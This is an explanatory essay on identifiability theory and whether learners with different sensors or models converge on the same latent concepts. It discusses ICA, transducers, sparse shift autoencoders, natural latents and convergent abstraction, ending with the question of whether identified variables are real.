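If Alice has a camera and Bob has a sonar, they have different observations to predict. They could still agree if each of them recovered the factors that generated the data. Suppose there are two independent uniform factors, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each with unit variance. Alice's sensors measure $2s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 + 2s_2$, as in the PCA example, while Bob's measure $3s_1$ and $s_2$.

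| Method both learners use | Alice finds | Bob finds |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$ | $s_1$ and $s_2$ |
| ICA | $s_1$ and $s_2$ | $s_1$ and $s_2$ |

Two learners that use PCA stop agreeing on the factors when their sensors differ, but two that use ICA still agree. Learners that share a mistaken criterion generally won't agree if their sensors differ, so agreement across sensors is better evidence that they are right than agreement between two training runs. This evidence is weaker than it looks for vision and language models, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both reflect what people notice.

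Different sensors also limit what Alice and Bob can share. A sonar doesn't register colour, so at best they will both have a concept of position.

### The same class of model

Perhaps Alice and Bob would agree if they predicted both what they will see and what would happen after anything they might do. Cifuentes (2026) studies this case in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. A transducer is a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, produces an output and moves to a new state, possibly at random. Its interface lists the probability of every output sequence given every action sequence. Two world models with the same interface therefore make the same predictions about every course of action.

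For example, a device alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while the action is "continue", and repeats its last output when the action is "stay". Two hidden states are enough to model it. A four-state machine can give the same outputs for the same actions, and merging its states in pairs gives the two-state machine.

Machines with the same interface can't always be shrunk in this way to one smallest machine, so we can't conclude that all the learners share even that structure. Earlier work had shown this for unrestricted transducers. Cifuentes proves that, for some simple interfaces, machines with identical behaviour still differ greatly in structure even when small errors are tolerated.

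A unique smallest machine does exist in two restricted classes, predictive and linear transducers. In a predictive transducer, the current state, action and output determine the next state. In a linear transducer, matrices update a state vector, and the "probabilities" inside the machine may be negative. Cifuentes shows that the structure of a finite-dimensional linear transducer is also robust, meaning that the smallest machines for all sufficiently similar interfaces map to a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds for predictive transducers under further assumptions.

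Alice and Bob can agree about the effects of every possible action and still have unrelated hidden states, unless they also use the right kind of model. Whether neural networks use that kind is an empirical question. Experiments have found signs of predictive transducers in them, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that found linear ones.

Learners who describe the world at different levels of detail may use different numbers of latent variables. For example, Alice may describe a gas by its temperature, and Bob by the positions and speeds of its molecules. No smooth invertible map relates one number to billions of numbers, so the usual theorems don't apply. But Bob can still calculate the temperature from the speeds, so a theorem that required only a function from Bob's latent variables to Alice's could cover this case.

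### Data that vary enough

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Someone can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

The sparse shift autoencoder, a method intended mainly for interpreting language models, learns from pairs of texts in which some unknown concepts have changed. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. Suppose that in Alice's texts every complaint is about a delivery and all praise is about a product. Sentiment and topic then always change together, so she can't separate them. If Bob's texts also include praise for deliveries and complaints about products, he can. Bob therefore recovers two concepts and Alice only one, although neither has made a mistake. Similarly,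 a biologist whose drugs always alter two processes together can recover only a coarser causal model than a colleague with more selective drugs.

For the argument to work, Alice and Bob need sufficient variation of the same kind. Two learners can each have data that satisfy a theorem's conditions and still recover different variables, as the laboratory with a heater in each room and the laboratory with a boiler and a pump did. If the laboratories pooled their data, they would notice a conflict, because there is no pair of variables for which each of the four tools acts on only one variable.

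### Small enough to be the same concept

Most people would agree that a learner that returns $\tanh T$ has the concept of temperature, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers measure the same thing. It is less clear whether a learner that returns only weighted sums of the circuit's four factors has the concept, because it has no single coordinate for temperature.

The claim that two learners share a concept is nearly empty unless we restrict which translations between their representations count, because an invertible function connects any two representations that lose no information, however scrambled. How far to restrict them depends on what the translation is for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that recovery up to an affine map is enough for sorting inputs into two classes. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations, would need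 recovery of the concept's block of coordinates, and editing a single piece of knowledge would need elementwise recovery. These are proposals, and which kind of recovery is enough in practice remains open.

The rotated model in the previous section illustrates the difference. A linear classifier can read position and hue equally well from the original or the rotated version, but editing one coordinate of the rotated version changes both position and hue.

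### Conditions on the latent variable itself

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the requirement of a shared model class with conditions on the latent variable. Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of two observed quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which may be two regions of a gas or two batches of measurements. They may disagree about everything else. Each has a latent variable $\Lambda$ that explains all the dependence between the two parts, a condition called mediation:

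$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that each part alone determines it:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

For a gas in equilibrium, temperature approximately meets both conditions. We can find the temperature by measuring either of two distant regions, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one region from the details of the other.

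According to the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

Naturalness is enough to guarantee this. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, but $f_1(X_1)$ still always equals $f_2(X_2)$. Two independent quantities that are always equal must both be constant, so Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

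For the converse, Bob may use $X_1$ as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once he knows $X_1$, nothing in it can still depend on $X_2$. So Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of $X_2$, so it satisfies the redundancy condition.

If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other. The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits of dependence between the parts, and each part determines Alice's latent to within $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, then Bob's latent determines Alice's to within $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits.

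| | Typical identifiability theorem | Natural latents theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob agree on | The distribution of all observations | The distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the split between them |
| Bob's model | Same class as Alice's | Any, if his latent mediates |
| Alice's latent | Any that her model class allows | Must mediate and be redundant |
| Conclusion | Each learner's latents determine the other's, in a restricted way | Bob's latent determines Alice's |

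The theorem almost completely drops the premise about model classes and allows Alice and Bob to describe the world at different levels of detail, but its conclusion is weaker. If Bob's latent is the full microscopic state of one region, he could calculate the temperature, but the theorem doesn't imply that he has done so or that any part of his model represents it. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners to use natural latents. A natural latent carries the least information that still explains the dependence between the parts, which should suit a learner with limited capacity, and each part determines it, which should suit a learner that has to cope with missing inputs. They present this as an intuition, and it isn't part of the proof.

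### Identifiable but not natural

Suppose Alice again has the measurements $x_1 = 2s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 + 2s_2$, where the two factors are independent and uniform, and each measurement is one part. Linear ICA identifies $s_1$ and $s_2$ up to order and scale. Together, the factors also mediate between the measurements, since they determine both.

But they aren't redundant, because no single measurement determines either factor. If $x_1 = 0$, then $s_1 = -s_2/2$, which can be anything between −0.87 and 0.87. If $x_2 = 0$, $s_1$ can take any value in its range.

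This mixture has no natural latent. For each $x_1$, an interval of values of $x_2$ is possible, and $f_2$ would have to take the same value throughout it. The intervals for neighbouring values of $x_1$ overlap, so $f_2$ would have to be constant everywhere, and a constant can't explain the measurements' correlation of 0.8.

Alice therefore has no guarantee that Bob won't use $x_1$ as his latent. If Bob instead looks for independent factors behind a linear mixture, he will find $s_1$ and $s_2$, as she did. Their agreement depends on their shared assumption about the model.

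The answer changes if two more microphones record two further mixtures of the same voices, and each part consists of two microphones. If there is no noise and each pair can be unmixed, either pair determines both voices, so $(s_1, s_2)$ is a natural latent. But so is $(s_1 + s_2,\ s_1 - s_2)$, because any invertible function of a natural latent is also natural. Naturalness therefore identifies the two voices only as a block, and separating them requires assumptions like those of ICA.

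### Natural without independent components

The bias of a coin shows the reverse. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two batches of 1,000 tosses, and let the bias be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. Either batch alone also gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of at most 0.016, so the bias is roughly redundant. Neither property requires several independent sources, a non-Gaussian distribution or an invertible mixing function.

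Wentworth and Lorell do the calculation for a cruder quantity, the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median, mostly from coins with a bias close to one half. Any latent that mediates exactly, such as the bias, must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

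The bias itself fits the definition less neatly, because no finite number of tosses determines a real number exactly, so we have to round it. Suppose we sort the bias into ten equal intervals. By a rough calculation, either batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the interval. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the interval leaves about 1 bit of this unexplained. Narrower intervals would explain more of the shared information but would be harder to determine from a batch. As the number of tosses grows, the batches share more information, while a suitable choice of intervals keeps both the uncertainty and the unexplained information roughly constant. The bias is therefore approximately natural, in the sense that these two errors become small relative to what the batches share.

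Whether the bias is redundant also depends on how the data are divided into parts. A single toss reveals almost nothing about the bias, so the bias isn't redundant over individual tosses. A weaker form of redundancy requires only that the remaining tosses determine the bias when any one is dropped. But Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of parts, so they recommend dividing 1,000 rolls of a die into two groups of 500.

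Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given that shared value. The theorem shows which concepts would translate between learners, but not how many such concepts the world contains.

### Structure in the world or in the learners

The theorem that independence alone can't identify nonlinear factors can be used to support two opposite conclusions about shared abstractions. A sceptic can argue that because the data leave the factors undetermined, any agreement between learners must come from shared biases. Today's networks have similar architectures and training methods, and they all learn from human data. On this view, a mind built differently would have no reason to agree with them.

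A defender of the claim can reply that the theorem shows only that convergence needs some structure beyond independence. Very different learners could converge if they all encounter the kinds of structure that later theorems use, such as changing variances or several views of the same object.

The sceptic is right that the learners must share some assumption. Even time-contrastive learning requires the learner to treat the mixing function as fixed while the factors change. But the shared assumption can be weak. For natural latents, it is little more than the requirement that the latent explain the dependence between two parts of the world. So the disagreement is about how much of the necessary structure comes from the world, which the theorems can't settle.

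*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, takes a position between the two and compares shared concepts to convergent evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all of them had to swim fast. Squid also hunt in the sea but look very different, because the shark's shape depends on having a backbone. On this view, learners under similar pressures in similar environments would likewise form similar concepts, but the similarity could disappear if their architecture or training changed.

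The essay's main example is a study of image classifiers by Fort and colleagues. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about normal photographs, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make one label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on the same image at several resolutions and required consistent answers. The changes that fooled these classifiers made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, the attack drew a dark outline and used the white pixels as snow. The photographs evidently contained enough information for a more human-like concept, but the classifiers learned it only with the added constraint.

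The argument from identifiability is also limited because it assumes equal predictions only on the inputs that the learners' data contain. Two networks can make the same predictions on every ordinary photograph, and therefore have last-layer representations that match up to a linear map on those photographs, yet respond differently to images that no camera would produce.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a similar lesson. Models trained on several tasks developed matching geometric representations even when they had no task in common. The researchers then trained the models further to add new cities to the models' world. Some tasks, which the researchers call divergent, prevented the new cities from fitting into the existing representation, so the earlier convergence did not extend to those cities.

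A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the relevant pressures are practically universal, because every learner has to predict well and save time and memory. Even agents with different senses should then share many concepts, and contingent convergence and natural abstraction would rarely differ. The classifiers are evidence against this objection, since they were under pressure to predict well and still learned a concept unlike ours. A defender could answer that they were poor learners on a narrow task. Deciding between the two views would require varying the learners much more than most experiments have, while keeping the world the same.

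The essay's author cares about the difference because of moral concepts. An AI system's idea of goodness might match ours in ordinary cases but diverge from ours when something optimizes hard for it, as the idea of an apple did. The reader who defended natural abstractions also doubted that goodness is a natural abstraction.

### Are the identified variables real?

In 1984 the statistician Brian Everitt criticized factor analysts for naming their factors and then treating them as real things. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes his view that a latent variable contains nothing beyond the observed variables and the model. On this view, "verbal ability" is shorthand for correlations between tests. Everitt still thought latent variables were useful as stand-ins for the concepts of a scientific theory.

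Most proofs of identifiability assume that certain factors generated the data, so they can't establish that those factors exist. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues conclude that identifiability is about what structure a learner can recover, "not about what entities exist". They treat the true factors in a theorem as a formal reference point. The data determine a class of equivalent descriptions and the relations that all of them preserve, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues connect this idea to structuralism in the philosophy of science, and to Poincaré's argument that equations and relations often survive scientific revolutions even when the entities in the old theory don't.

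The example of the two heated laboratories makes this view attractive, because a structuralist can accept both laboratories' descriptions and study how they relate. Someone who believes in a single true set of factors has to say that one description is wrong, although no measurement of the rooms would show which.

But the view is less convincing when someone has independent access to the factors. The experimenters who built the light tunnel set the angles of its polarizers themselves, so the angles were more than a convenient summary of the camera's images, and a method that failed to find them had missed something real. Everitt's description is also too strong for hidden variables that later become measurable, as when biologists find the gene behind an inherited trait.

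Realism may matter less to the claim about shared abstractions than it seems. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that we can ask whether methods agree without asking whether any of them found the true factors, and that the first question is probably easier to answer. A shared assumption could by itself explain agreement between learners with identical sensors, but it is much less likely to be the whole explanation if Alice's camera and Bob's sonar lead to the same coordinate for position. The simplest alternative is that both sensors respond to the object's position.
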